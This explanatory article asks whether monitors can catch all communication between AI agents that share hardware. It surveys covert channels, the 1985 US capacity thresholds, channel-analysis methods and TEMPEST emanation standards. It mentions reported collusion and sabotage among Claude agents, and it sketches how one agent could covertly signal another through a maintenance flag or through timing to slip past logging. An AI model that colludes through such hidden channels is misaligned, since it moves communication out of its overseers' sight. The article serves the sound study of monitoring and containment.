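# Can all communication between AI agents on shared hardware or premises be monitored?

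## What monitoring sees and what a covert channel is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Companies now run agents in teams, and whoever oversees a team mostly reads the messages the agents exchange, the commands they run and the files they change. A logged channel is a route whose messages the operator records and can review, and a monitor is the person or program that reviews the records. Agents are co-located if they share a chip, a machine, a rack, a room or a building. Co-located agents also share resources that are not intended for messages, such as processor time, memory, electric power and air. Two programs can use such a resource to pass information deliberately. Computer scientists call this route a covert channel and have studied covert channels since the early 1970s.

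An operator who logs every message between two agents may still miss some of what passes between them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had 1,000 agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked without internet access in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others but is supposed to be isolated from them. The agents coordinated through a shared database and a shared file store, and every request to either went through one gateway. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed every action. This is about as thorough as logging of messages and commands gets, but such records still leave out most of what a command does to the hardware, such as how heavily it loads the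 processor or how long it makes other programs wait.

The gap matters because groups of agents sometimes misbehave together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Agents that collude over a logged channel leave a record for a monitor to find, but a covert channel leaves nothing that looks like a message.

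### How an agent touches hardware

An agent runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* described one version in January 2026. A program turns the user's request into text for the model, the model outputs a request to use a tool, and the program runs the tool and feeds back the result. This repeats until the model writes a closing message. OpenAI pointed out that this message often isn't the main output, since the tools can change the machine they run on.

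Two sets of hardware are therefore involved. The developer's servers compute the model's text, and the model neither chooses the server nor runs its own programs there. The tools can run on other machines. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) described a service built on this split, in which the model and its control loop are separate from the sandbox, the closed-off environment where code runs. The loop sends the sandbox a tool's name and an input, and gets back a string of text. The system records events in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. The sandbox's location varies by product. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), code from its chat application runs in containers on the company's servers, code from its programming agent runs directly on the user's computer, and code from its office agent runs in a virtual machine on the user's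 desktop.

Most hardware channels require the ability to run code, because the sender has to put load on a processor, disk or memory bus and the receiver has to measure the result. An agent that can only write text can do neither, although varying how much it writes has some effect on the servers that compute the text. An operator could close most of these channels by denying agents a command line, but the agents would lose most of their usefulness.

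Code leaves a trace too, because the monitor records each command. This is a real advantage over the older cases in computer security, where nobody was reading the commands. But the log holds only the text of each command and its output, so a heavy computation run for its result can look much like one run for its effect on a neighbour. Isolation can also block the operator's own monitoring tools. Anthropic found that its customers' security software could not inspect activity inside the office agent's virtual machine.

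### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the founding text on covert channels, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, a "service", on private data. A service that does its job badly leaves the wrong output as evidence, but one that leaks the data to its owner will generally leave no sign. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. For AI agents, the operator corresponds to the customer, one agent to the service, and a second agent to the owner who waits for the data.

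Lampson listed seven ways out:

- The service remembers the data and returns it when its owner next calls.
- It writes the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory.
- It creates a temporary file, which no system could reasonably forbid, and its owner checks for the file before it disappears.
- It sends a message through the system's own facility for communication between programs.
- It hides the data in its bill, a copy of which must go to the owner. A restricted format for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits; cutting it to zero takes far more drastic measures.
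- It exploits file locks. Where the system stops one program from writing to a file that another is reading, mere permission to read is enough to signal.
- It varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and a program running at the same time observes the change in the system's performance.

Lampson sorted these channels into three classes. Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are supposed to carry information, and the leaked data travels with it. A logged message with a second meaning hidden in its wording would belong here. Lampson reserved "covert" for channels not intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on system load. Later writers widened the term to include storage channels, and the wider sense is now standard.

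Lampson considered confinement certain if a program keeps no memory from one call to the next and calls no other program. He called this total isolation and judged it impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His weaker rule allows a confined program to call other programs if each is either trusted or confined too. Confinement then depends entirely on the operating system, which cannot itself be confined and so must block every channel it creates. Lampson's argument depends on enumerating these channels. He thought their number large but finite, but doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

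Lampson proposed two further conditions for the legitimate and covert classes. Masking means the caller determines everything the confined program puts into those channels. For the bill, the caller computes the price beforehand from published terms, as with a purchase order. Enforcement means the operating system makes the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating otherwise unnecessary disk traffic. Lampson expected enforcement to use a lot of resources. A caller willing to accept some leakage could instead limit the capacity of the channels.

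AI agents fit these conditions badly. They rely on memory, and the agents in the Fermat run kept notes in the database and read one another's. Masking would require the operator to fix in advance how much processor time and disk traffic each agent may show, which is feasible for a payroll program but much less so for an agent whose next step nobody can predict. In many settings that leaves the easier option of capping a covert channel's capacity, as official US limits did from 1985.

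### Storage, timing and side channels

The National Computer Security Center's *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* (1993), a US government manual, considers several definitions and prefers one based on policy, under which communication between two parties is covert if and only if the security policy forbids them to communicate. A shared database is therefore not a covert channel if the operator has approved it. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) adds that the two parties cooperate and that neither exceeds its access rights. Ordinary permissions are little help against such a channel because each party does only what it is permitted to do.

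In a storage channel, one party changes a shared state and the other reads it. The *covert storage channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, allows the writing and reading to be indirect, and the indirect cases are the troublesome ones. The National Computer Security Center gave an example from the Unix operating system, which refuses to delete a directory with files in it. A program that isn't allowed to look inside the directory can still try to delete it, and learns from the refusal that the directory is not empty.

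In a timing channel, one party affects how long something takes and the other measures it. In the simplest case, two programs take turns on one processor, and each can tell from its own wait how long the other ran. Martin recounted that when Anthropic's engineers put their agents on a single shared machine, memory, disk or processor ran out at about 100 agents, and the engineers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs of that size. This was only accidental congestion, but a timing channel relies on the same effect and needs only a milder, deliberate form of it.

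Storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different in theory, as the National Computer Security Center conceded. A timing channel relies on a common clock, and if the parties replace the clock with a stored variable, they have a storage channel. In practice, a designer can often remove a storage channel by changing a rule of the operating system, though programs that depend on the old rule may break. Timing channels that come from shared hardware survive any such change. According to the Center's manual, covert channels will appear as long as programs share processors, buses, memory or input and output devices. Giving each processor its own cache (a small, fast memory) does not solve this, because the processors still compete for the path to main memory. Partitioning, which divides a resource so that one user's activity cannot affect another's, removes some channels but reduces performance.

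Most discussion of covert channels is about secrets getting out. The manual also covered information coming in, such as when an accounts program prints cheques based on hidden input from a user it should not trust. This may be more worrying for agents, because the input could be an instruction.

A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect that reveals information without a cooperating sender. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry covers leakage from cryptographic equipment and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. The survey *Whispering devices* covers such unwanted signals, also called compromising emanations, from information processing devices in general, and adds light to the list. The two literatures overlap heavily. A side channel becomes a covert channel when a program varies the effect on purpose, and the receiver's job should then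 be easier because the sender is cooperating.

### Channel capacity

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can carry information reliably. Noise lowers it. When other programs use the same resource, some bits arrive wrong, and the sender has to spend part of the rate on redundancy so that the receiver can correct them. For a channel that sends R binary symbols a second, each of which flips with probability p independently of the rest, the standard formula is

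C = R(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, that the noise adds to each symbol. At p = 0.11, about one symbol in nine arrives wrong. H(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so the channel keeps half its rate, and ten symbols a second carry five reliable bits. At p = 0.45 the receiver does barely better than guessing, but the channel keeps 0.7% of its rate, so 1,000 symbols a second still carry about 7 bits. Capacity reaches zero only at p = 0.5, where the received symbols are no better than coin tosses, so adding noise slows a channel but rarely removes it. These figures illustrate what Lampson said about his last example, that however small a program's effect on the system, a suitable code can get the information through, provided the effect is not zero.

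The formula gives an upper limit, and two real programs will usually fall short of it because they must also synchronize with each other. But the National Computer Security Center warned that parties can use several channels in parallel, so analyzing each channel alone can understate how much they can send in total.

Low rates add up over a day. A channel that carries one bit per second transfers 86,400 bits a day, or 10.8 kilobytes, which is roughly 1,800 words of plain English text. At a hundredth of a bit per second the daily total is 108 bytes, and at 1,000 bits per second it is 10.8 megabytes. Whether that is enough depends on the message. At one bit per second, a prearranged one-bit signal to start or stop takes one second, a 256-bit cryptographic key takes a little over four minutes, and a 100-gigabyte file takes about 25,000 years.

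### Degrees of co-location

What two agents share depends on how close together their code runs. Agents on one chip also share the machine, the rack and everything beyond. On the same chip or machine, a receiver needs little more than a clock. Farther away, it usually needs a sensor, such as a microphone or an antenna, or access to readings that the equipment already takes. Agents can share software at any distance. For example, two agents in different cities may use one database whose response time depends on its load.

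| Degree | What the agents share | What a receiver could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Processor time, caches, the path to memory | How long its own instructions take |
| Machine | Main memory, disks, operating system, power supply, fans | Delays, refusals and error messages, temperature readings |
| Rack | Power feed, network switch, airflow | Network delays, power and temperature readings |
| Room | Air, light, the radio environment | Sound, heat, light or radio signals |
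| Building | Mains wiring, cooling plant, internal network | Changes on the power line, network delays |

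## The US rules of 1985 for measuring covert channels

Lampson let operators tolerate a slow leak, but he gave no figure for how slow it had to be. The US Department of Defense supplied figures in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book. The criteria first appeared in August 1983, and the department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. They graded computer systems in divisions from D (lowest) to A (highest). The covert channel rules applied to multilevel systems, which hold data at several levels of secrecy and must stop a program at a high level from passing data to one at a low level.

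Higher classes had stricter requirements. According to the National Computer Security Center's 1993 manual, a developer who wanted class B2 had to search thoroughly for storage channels. Class B3 added timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of a precise specification. In all three classes the developer also had to determine the maximum rate of every channel found, by measurement or by engineering estimate. The developer had to list the channels and decide which to remove, slow down or watch, but did not have to remove them all.

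### Three thresholds

The figures were given as advice in a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The department considered a rate above 100 bits per second high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data at the output speed of an ordinary device.

A rate below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings, because every multilevel system had some slow channels deep in its design, and closing them could be very expensive. Between 1 and 100 bits per second, the developer could keep a channel if closing it would hurt performance too much. Wherever possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. Most ways of slowing a channel also slow the system for its legitimate users, but the department believed that recording its use did not.

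None of these reasons depends on the size of the secret. In his 1999 retrospective, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen poked fun at the figure of 100 bits per second, which he traced to a model of teletype that had almost disappeared. By then, hardware channels of thousands of bits per second were nearly unavoidable. He also noted that the most valuable information on a computer is probably a 512-bit encryption key. Even a channel at the auditing threshold would leak such a key in about an hour and a half.

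### Finding the channels: the shared resource matrix

The analysis starts with a search for covert channels. The best-known method comes from Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983). Kemmerer meant it to be usable by developers at every stage of a project, and tried it on three descriptions of the same system, one of them in plain English. The analyst draws up a table with a row for each operation that a program can request and a column for each shared attribute that programs can observe or change. An R means the operation reads the attribute or reveals something about it, and an M means the operation modifies it.

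In an invented example, AI agents A and B share one machine. Only A works on confidential files, and the operator forbids any message from A to B. Each agent can open only its own files. The machine raises a maintenance flag when disk space runs low, and the flag stays up until the operator clears it.

| Operation | Agent's own files | Free disk space | Maintenance flag | Next job number | Operator's log |
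|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file | M | R, M | M | | M |
| Read a file | R | | | | M |
| Delete a file | M | M | | | M |
| Start a job | | | | R, M | M |
| Show status | | (R) | R | | M |

Writing a file takes up disk space and fails if there is none left, so it both modifies and reads the free space. Starting a job assigns it the next number in a sequence and returns that number to the agent. "Show status" returns only the maintenance flag, but the machine sets the flag according to the free space, so an agent that reads the flag also learns something about the free space. The analyst therefore adds the R in brackets. The analyst repeats this step, called transitive closure, until it produces no new entries.

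Next, the analyst checks whether a forbidden pair could use each column that contains both an R and an M. The agents' own files drop out because the reader and the writer are always the same agent. The operator's log has no R, since neither agent can see it. Free disk space, the maintenance flag and the next job number remain, because A can change all three and B can observe them. Kemmerer's scheme also discards channels that the policy allows and channels that carry nothing useful. Whatever is left is a potential channel, which counts as real only if the analyst can find a sequence of steps that would transfer information.

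The results of an analysis are limited by the quality of the system description it uses. The Center compared two analyses of Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix. One was based on the reference manuals, and the other was an automated analysis of the source code. The first missed about half of the operations that the second found to affect one variable, and a third of those it found to affect another. A related analysis of the source code by hand took two programmer-years. Some automated tools instead raised too many alarms. On a Honeywell system called SCOMP, one tool left 68 suspicious flows for people to check, of which only 14 caused covert channels. On a twenty-line program, another tool reported 117 illegal flows, all but one of them false.

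The matrix helps least with timing channels. Kemmerer meant it for both storage and timing channels, and the Center agreed that it applies to both in principle, but found that it gives no specific help with timing. The University of Texas lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* restrict it to storage channels. In the example, an analyst could add a column for response time, but every operation takes some processor time and every caller can notice a delay, so every cell in the column would contain both R and M. The column would be correct but not much use for deciding what to fix.

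### Putting a rate on each channel

The Center wanted developers to calculate the worst case, assuming no noise, no other programs running and no time lost on synchronization. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by as much as 75%, but nobody can rely on them to be running.

The recommended method, due to Millen, counts messages. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly time t to send. The capacity is then

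C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t as t grows.

Most channels of practical interest have two states, and the time a symbol takes depends on whether it changes the state. If the two symbols that leave the state alone take times a and d, and the two that change it take b and c, N(t) grows like xᵗ, where x is the largest solution of

(1 − x⁻ᵃ)(1 − x⁻ᵈ) = x⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾,

and C = log₂ x. The developer only has to measure four durations.

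The Center calculated the capacity of two channels in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2 computer. One used the table that tracks files in use. Each symbol took between 18 and 30 milliseconds, and the capacity was 47.63 bits per second, too fast to accept without further thought. The other used Unix's refusal to delete a directory that contains files. The Center printed this channel's capacity as 0.512 bits per second, which appears to be a mistake. Its own solution for x gives 0.744, and using both symbols equally often already gives 0.572, more than the printed figure. At either 0.512 or 0.744 bits per second, the channel was slow enough to accept but fast enough to audit.

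### Removing, slowing and auditing

Partitioning a resource into fixed shares removes the channel but leaves some shares idle. A memory bus cannot be partitioned this way, but the system can run only programs with the same secrecy level at any one time. In the worst case, every waiting program has a different level, and all processors but one sit idle. The equivalent for AI agents would be to run agents at the same time only if they are already allowed to communicate with each other.

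Slowing a channel can reduce performance much less. The numbering of new processes, which resembles the job numbers in the example, created a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random reduces that rate to almost nothing, with almost no effect on performance. For channels that rely on using up a resource, such as disk space, the Center suggested delaying the error message that reports the shortage. Ordinary programs rarely receive this message, so the delay rarely affects them. Millen described a cruder version, a setting that lengthens every request to the operating system by a chosen number of milliseconds. A long enough delay can bring the rate down to any level, but presumably also makes the computer less useful.

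Auditing leaves the channel open and relies on someone to act on the record. An alternative is to vet the programs. One argument on Multicians, a site about the Multics operating system, is that a program should be allowed to run on secret data only after someone has examined it for Trojan horses, which are hostile code hidden in a program that appears useful. Examining an application for illegal signals should be easier than examining the core of an operating system. Vetting works less well for agents, because they write new programs as they work. The nearest substitute is a classifier that checks every command before it runs, but it has far less time than a human examiner.

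### The VAX security kernel and fuzzy time

Digital Equipment Corporation aimed for class A1 with its VAX security kernel, which ran several isolated virtual machines on one VAX computer. Many agents work in a similar arrangement today. The system performed well enough for Digital's developers to use it for their own work, but its processors competed for a single bus to memory, which created a fast timing channel. Gray reports in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that two programs on different processors could use this channel to pass more than 1,000 bits per second, more than ten times the rate that the Orange Book called high.

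In 1991, Wei-Ming Hu of Digital described fuzzy time, a set of techniques that make every clock a program can use inaccurate. The kernel delayed every event that could serve as a clock, such as a timer signal or the completion of a disk operation, until the next tick of a clock that ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver could then make only about 50 observations a second instead of 1,000. Each processor also had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender could not tell when the receiver was observing.

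Hu reported that the method reduced the channel to below ten bits per second. It used 5 to 6% of processor capacity on benchmarks with several programs running, and the Center considered it practical even where performance is very important.

Gray was less satisfied. He learned from Hu and a colleague that the team had written a sender and a receiver and timed them on the real system. Such a test gives only a lower bound on capacity, since a better pair of programs might send more, whereas the Orange Book asked for the maximum. Hu's team believed that the true capacity was too hard to calculate, and Gray came to the same conclusion, although he left the problem open. To work out what the channel could carry in a tenth of a second, he would have had to optimize over 2¹⁰⁰ possible input sequences.

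He also had practical complaints. Fuzzy time deprives real-time programs of an accurate clock, and it needs so many random numbers that the designers had settled for lower-quality ones, which an attacker might predict. Every disk request waits for a tick on the way out and another on the way back, but the published figures covered only throughput, not response time.

Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, gave some support to the worry about cleverer programs. His model of a system with the VAX kernel's average interval predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, five times the rate that Hu had reported and fifty times what the Orange Book found acceptable. This rate was not measured, and the channel may not have been the one that Hu's team timed. Trostle thought that redesigning the scheduler, which decides which program runs when, could close or reduce the channels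 he had found.

Gray proposed making the bus switch at random between a secure and an insecure mode. Programs still have accurate clocks, and the operator can calculate exactly how much performance the system loses for each reduction in the channel's capacity. Setting the bus permanently to secure mode closes the channel.

Digital cancelled the VAX project, so fuzzy time was never tested with paying customers. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen (Short Paper)* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) revived the idea for virtual machines in cloud computing.

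### The dispute over capacity

Researchers had adopted capacity as a measure because older models of information flow could show only whether information flowed, not how much. Millen (1987) connected covert channels to the mathematics of communication over noisy lines, which offered some hope of measuring the flow. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected that the field had come to rely too heavily on capacity, which is a long-run average and may not reflect the leak of a short secret.

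They made the point with a noiseless channel that keeps getting slower. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls toward zero as n grows, and the capacity is zero. But every bit arrives intact, and the first four take only 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, ten bits take 17 minutes and twenty bits take 12 days. The channel is too slow for stealing a database, but it can send a "yes" or "no" in one tick. Another of their example channels carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, so its capacity is also zero.

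Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion" based on the length of the message in bits, the time it takes, and the percentage that arrives correctly. The designer decides which combinations are tolerable for a given system, and can tighten the limits when the secrets become more sensitive.

The maintenance flag in the invented example is a channel of this sort. It carries one bit and then nothing until the operator clears it. If the operator does so once a month, the average rate is far below one bit in ten seconds, so nobody following the thresholds would audit it. Agent A can still use it to tell agent B to begin something they have planned.

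The Center had noticed the problem a year earlier but drew a different conclusion. Its manual described "transient" channels, which transfer a fixed amount of data and then stop. Ordinary capacity figures do not apply to them, and the Center considered them a threat only if the amount was large. This is reasonable for bulk data, and Moskowitz and Kang agreed that capacity suits long files sent over long periods. But they proposed no values for the three parts of their own criterion and left the trade-offs with performance to future work. A developer in 1994 could apply the old thresholds at once but would have had to choose values for the new criterion.

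They also held that practical high-assurance systems can never eliminate covert channels entirely, because closing them all would make the systems less reliable. A low-level program that sends an update to a high-level one needs an acknowledgement to know the update arrived, and the high-level program can pass information through the timing of its reply. A system that suppresses the acknowledgement closes this channel but may lose data without anyone noticing.

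Adding noise also reduces performance. Moskowitz and Kang analyzed a database in which a low-level user's update goes through only if every higher-level user agrees, so a single high-level user can signal through the outcome. Random refusals by the others make the signal less reliable. With 13 others who each refuse 10% of the time, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt, down from 1. In normal use, when all 15 participants refuse at this rate, a successful update takes nearly five attempts on average. For acknowledgements, they had a better remedy called the pump, which stores messages on their way up and sends its own acknowledgements after random delays that depend on how fast the high-level side has recently been replying. They reported that the pump lowers covert capacity without reducing performance and makes it hard to send even a very small covert message quickly.

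In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), Proctor and Neumann were more hopeful and called for fundamental changes to the architecture of multilevel systems. Millen recalled that they had an idea for a disk server with no covert channels. Nobody built it, and Millen said this was because sponsors did not want to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done."

A more basic doubt is whether anyone would go to the trouble of using a covert channel. According to Millen, an attacker must plant a Trojan horse that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and leaks it slowly to a cooperating program at a lower security level, all without setting off an alarm. When someone at a workshop asked whether anybody had really tried this, Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, said yes. Millen reported no details, so the answer shows little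 more than that it has happened.

Much of that list is already in place for AI agents. The operator gives one agent the sensitive data, starts the other at the same time and lets both write code. The old rules also assumed that the people using the computer were trustworthy and that only the program was suspect. Gray observed that users who wanted to leak secrets could pass notes in the park. An agent can't do that, and if the operator logs its ordinary messages, the covert channel may be its only way to communicate privately.

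### What later schemes kept

Canada and a group of European countries also wrote evaluation criteria. *The covert channel problem* (1996) found that many systems still had processes that communicated covertly, despite the guidelines in these criteria and the American ones. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the national ones, at first kept covert channel analysis as a separate requirement at its higher levels of assurance and later merged it into general vulnerability analysis. NIST's catalogue of security controls still includes covert channel analysis. The duties are much the same as in 1985, to identify the channels and estimate their maximum rates, but each organization now chooses what rate it will accept.

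## Emanation standards: TEMPEST and its countermeasures

The rules of 1985 dealt with what programs can do to one another inside a computer system, while an older body of rules deals with signals that leave the equipment. Any machine that switches electric currents gives off some radio energy, disturbs its own power supply and makes some sound, and these effects can vary with the data in the machine. Effects from which a listener can recover the data are called compromising emanations. TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the study of these emanations and for the standards that limit them. The standards are probably the most detailed rules on physical leakage anywhere, so they are an obvious place to look for ways of keeping AI agents apart, although the officials who wrote them were concerned with spies listening from outside the building.

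### A discovery made twice

Armies learned in the First World War that signals leak from telephone wires. *Emission Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, recounts that field telephones in Flanders used the ground as their return wire. By 1915, listening posts with amplifiers could pick up speech from 100 yards away and Morse code from 300.

TEMPEST proper began with a cipher machine. The main public account is *TEMPEST*, a secret 1972 article that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, released with cuts in 2007. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2. It mixed each message with a one-time tape, a roll of random key, which makes the cipher unbreakable if its users never reuse a tape. But a researcher in a Bell laboratory noticed by accident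 that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room spiked whenever the machine advanced a step. After studying the spikes, he could read the original message from them.

Bell reported the effect to the Army's Signal Corps, which doubted that anyone could exploit something so faint in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre and about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They listened for roughly an hour, and within another three or four hours they had recovered about three quarters of the text the centre had been encrypting.

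Within about six months, Bell had proposed three remedies: shielding, which encloses the source in metal; filtering, which blocks signals on power and data lines; and masking, which hides the signal among others. Bell built a modified mixer with shielding and filtering, but had to encase the machine almost completely. The casing trapped heat, hindered maintenance and made some controls hard to reach, and the Army would have had to send its machines back to be modified. The Signal Corps rejected the modified mixer and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each centre. The edge of such a zone is 50 feet from the middle, closer than the Bell engineers had been on Varick Street.

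Then the war ended, the people involved went back to civilian life, and the files were dispersed or destroyed. In 1951 the CIA experimented with the same mixer and read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters worked fairly well on the lines but did not stop radio emissions. A new policy required signals intelligence sites to control the area within 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or get a waiver. NSA admitted that the 200-foot figure was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most stations could be expected to maintain, and nobody had shown that interception failed beyond it.

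The zone did prove useful for inspections. In 1962, an officer on a routine check around a small cipher centre in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital across the street, and the antenna was gone by the next day.

Further research mostly turned up more leaks. Every cipher machine that NSA tested radiated. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line changed with the number of rotors in motion. Engineers altered teletypewriters so that each character produced one spike instead of five, but its height still depended on the character, and analysts could still read it quickly. Microphones could also pick up usable sound from a machine, though usually only in the same room, and even there a sheet of paper in front of a keyboard could spoil the recording. Ordinary sound-absorbing tiles helped the listener by removing echoes. NSA conceded that it was finding new leaks faster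 than it was learning to stop them.

### The countermeasures in decibels

Engineers state the strength of a countermeasure in decibels (dB), a logarithmic measure of the ratio between two power levels. A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power, 20 dB leaves a hundredth, and the decibel losses from successive obstacles are added together.

Distance is the simplest countermeasure. In open space a radio signal spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance d, so the loss between d₁ and d₂ is

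L = 20 log₁₀(d₂/d₁).

From 1 to 20 metres the loss is 26 dB, which leaves 1/400 of the power. From 1 to 100 metres it is 40 dB, which leaves 1/10,000. Each doubling of the distance adds 6 dB, so the signal loses as much between 1 and 10 metres as between 10 and 100. A listener who moved from 80 feet away, the distance at Varick Street, to the later policy's 200 feet would lose only 8 dB. Very close to the source the field falls faster than the formula predicts, and along a cable or water pipe it can fall much more slowly. NSA put the reach of emanations at half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and at a mile or more along conductors.

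Shielding can reduce emissions far more than distance can, and in far less space. According to IEEE's overview *Tempest / Data Security*, a metal enclosure weakens escaping fields by tens of decibels. An excellent shield of 100 dB cuts their power by a factor of ten billion, the same reduction as moving a listener from 1 metre away to 100 kilometres away. But this requires an enclosure without gaps. If signals escape along a cable through the wall with a loss of only 40 dB, the whole enclosure provides only about 40 dB of protection, however thick its walls are. Servers need openings for power, data and a great deal of cooling air, and each opening needs its own treatment.

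A filter on a wire passes the signals that the line is supposed to carry and weakens the rest. NSA's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), the most detailed public US installation rules, gives a reduction of at least 100 dB for one type of digital-line filter, provided the filter has its own power supply and good shielding. An optical isolator, which replaces a stretch of wire with light in a glass fibre, can exceed 120 dB, a trillionfold reduction. NSA preferred isolators for demanding cases because a filter always leaves a conducting path for the signals it is built to pass. Similarly, a power-line filter has to let power through, so it will probably not stop a program that deliberately signals by slowly raising and lowering the machine's power consumption.

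Masking raises the noise around a signal without weakening the signal itself. If a signal is as strong as the background noise, and nine other machines each add the same amount of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to one in ten, a loss of 10 dB. It takes about 400 such machines to match the effect of moving the listener from 1 to 20 metres away, and about 10,000 to match a move to 100 metres. These figures favour the defender because they treat the other machines as pure noise and assume that the listener receives all of them equally well.

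For two agents that cooperate, what matters is how far these losses reduce channel capacity. With a bandwidth of B hertz, signal power S and random noise of power N, the capacity is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical radio channel with a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz, where the signal and the noise are equally strong at 1 metre.

| Countermeasure | Loss | Capacity |
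|---|---|---|
| None, receiver at 1 metre | 0 dB | 1,000 bits per second |
| Nine equally strong machines nearby | 10 dB | 140 bits per second |
| Receiver at 20 metres | 26 dB | 3.6 bits per second |
| Receiver at 100 metres | 40 dB | 0.14 bits per second |
| Complete shield, receiver at 1 metre | 100 dB | One bit in 80 days |

At 100 metres, this channel carries slightly more than one bit every ten seconds, a rate that would have been acceptable under the 1985 thresholds but still worth auditing. If a stronger sender produces a signal 40 dB above the noise at 1 metre, the receiver at 100 metres still gets 1,000 bits per second. Capacity falls in proportion to signal power only when the signal is already weak, so the protection that distance gives depends on how strongly the source can emit.

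### Levels, zones, red and black

Modern standards combine these countermeasures so nobody has to pay for all of them at once. *TEMPEST standards and guides* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024) sorts them into equipment tests, building zoning and installation rules.

NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels, from A (the strictest) to C. Public descriptions of the levels come largely from manufacturers. AG Neovo's *What Is TEMPEST?* states that level A assumes a listener up to 1 metre away and level B one about 20 metres away. etm4u's *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards* puts the distance for level C at more than 100 metres. The three US levels, I to III, roughly correspond to NATO's. By the formula above, a listener at 100 metres receives 40 dB less than one at 1 metre, so a level C machine can presumably radiate much more than a level A machine.

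Zoning rates a building by how much it weakens signals. Under the US procedure, engineers measure the loss of test signals through the structure and compare it with the loss between two antennas 20 metres apart in an open field. A building that weakens signals by 14 dB more than the open-field reference protects as well as 100 metres of open ground. Officials can then put leaky equipment deep inside a good building and save the expensive equipment for exposed rooms. Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) publishes its version of this trade-off in *Availability of shielded devices*. For secret data, it requires a level A device in the zone of 8 to 20 metres and accepts progressively weaker classes in more distant zones, down to the weakest class beyond 1,000 metres.

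The installation rules divide equipment into red, which handles secret information in unencrypted form, and black, which handles only encrypted or ordinary information. A red device may be wired directly to another red device, but its signal must be encrypted before it reaches a black one. The rules also keep red and black equipment physically apart, because a black telephone line that runs past a red computer can pick up the computer's signal and carry it out of the building.

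The distances in NSA's guidance depend on the equipment's level and on the inspectable space, the area around the equipment where interception is impractical or where the government has legal authority to find and remove a listening device. For a level II computer with between 20 and 100 metres of inspectable space, NSA recommended 1 metre between the computer and any black equipment, black power line or black signal line that leaves the space. Red and black cables should be 5 centimetres apart, or 15 if they run in parallel for more than 30 metres. The computer should not share a power circuit with a radio transmitter, or with black equipment whose lines leave the space, unless one side has a filter. It should also be at least 3 metres from any transmitter. Metal pipes and air ducts that cross the boundary may need a section of non-conducting material. A certified government specialist decides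 which of these measures a site needs.

These countermeasures are expensive. Anderson wrote in *Emission Security* that the operations room of an air base can have thousands of cables leading out of it, and that filtering them and keeping red and black apart can cost millions. Shielded equipment is also expensive, partly because manufacturers make it in small quantities for military buyers.

### What remains secret

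The principles of TEMPEST are public, but according to IEEE, most emission limits and test procedures remain classified. In the released text of NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), even some headings in the chapter on limits are blacked out. Under the US Department of Defense's construction criteria for secure facilities, *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), a TEMPEST weakness or recommended countermeasure becomes classified once a document links it to a physical location. An AI company without access to the classified limits and test procedures can copy the layout of a secure room, but it cannot check whether a particular server would pass level B. The Council of the EU observed in 2012 that buyers of TEMPEST products often cannot verify that a product meets the standard and have to trust the seller, unless they ask a national authority for confirmation.

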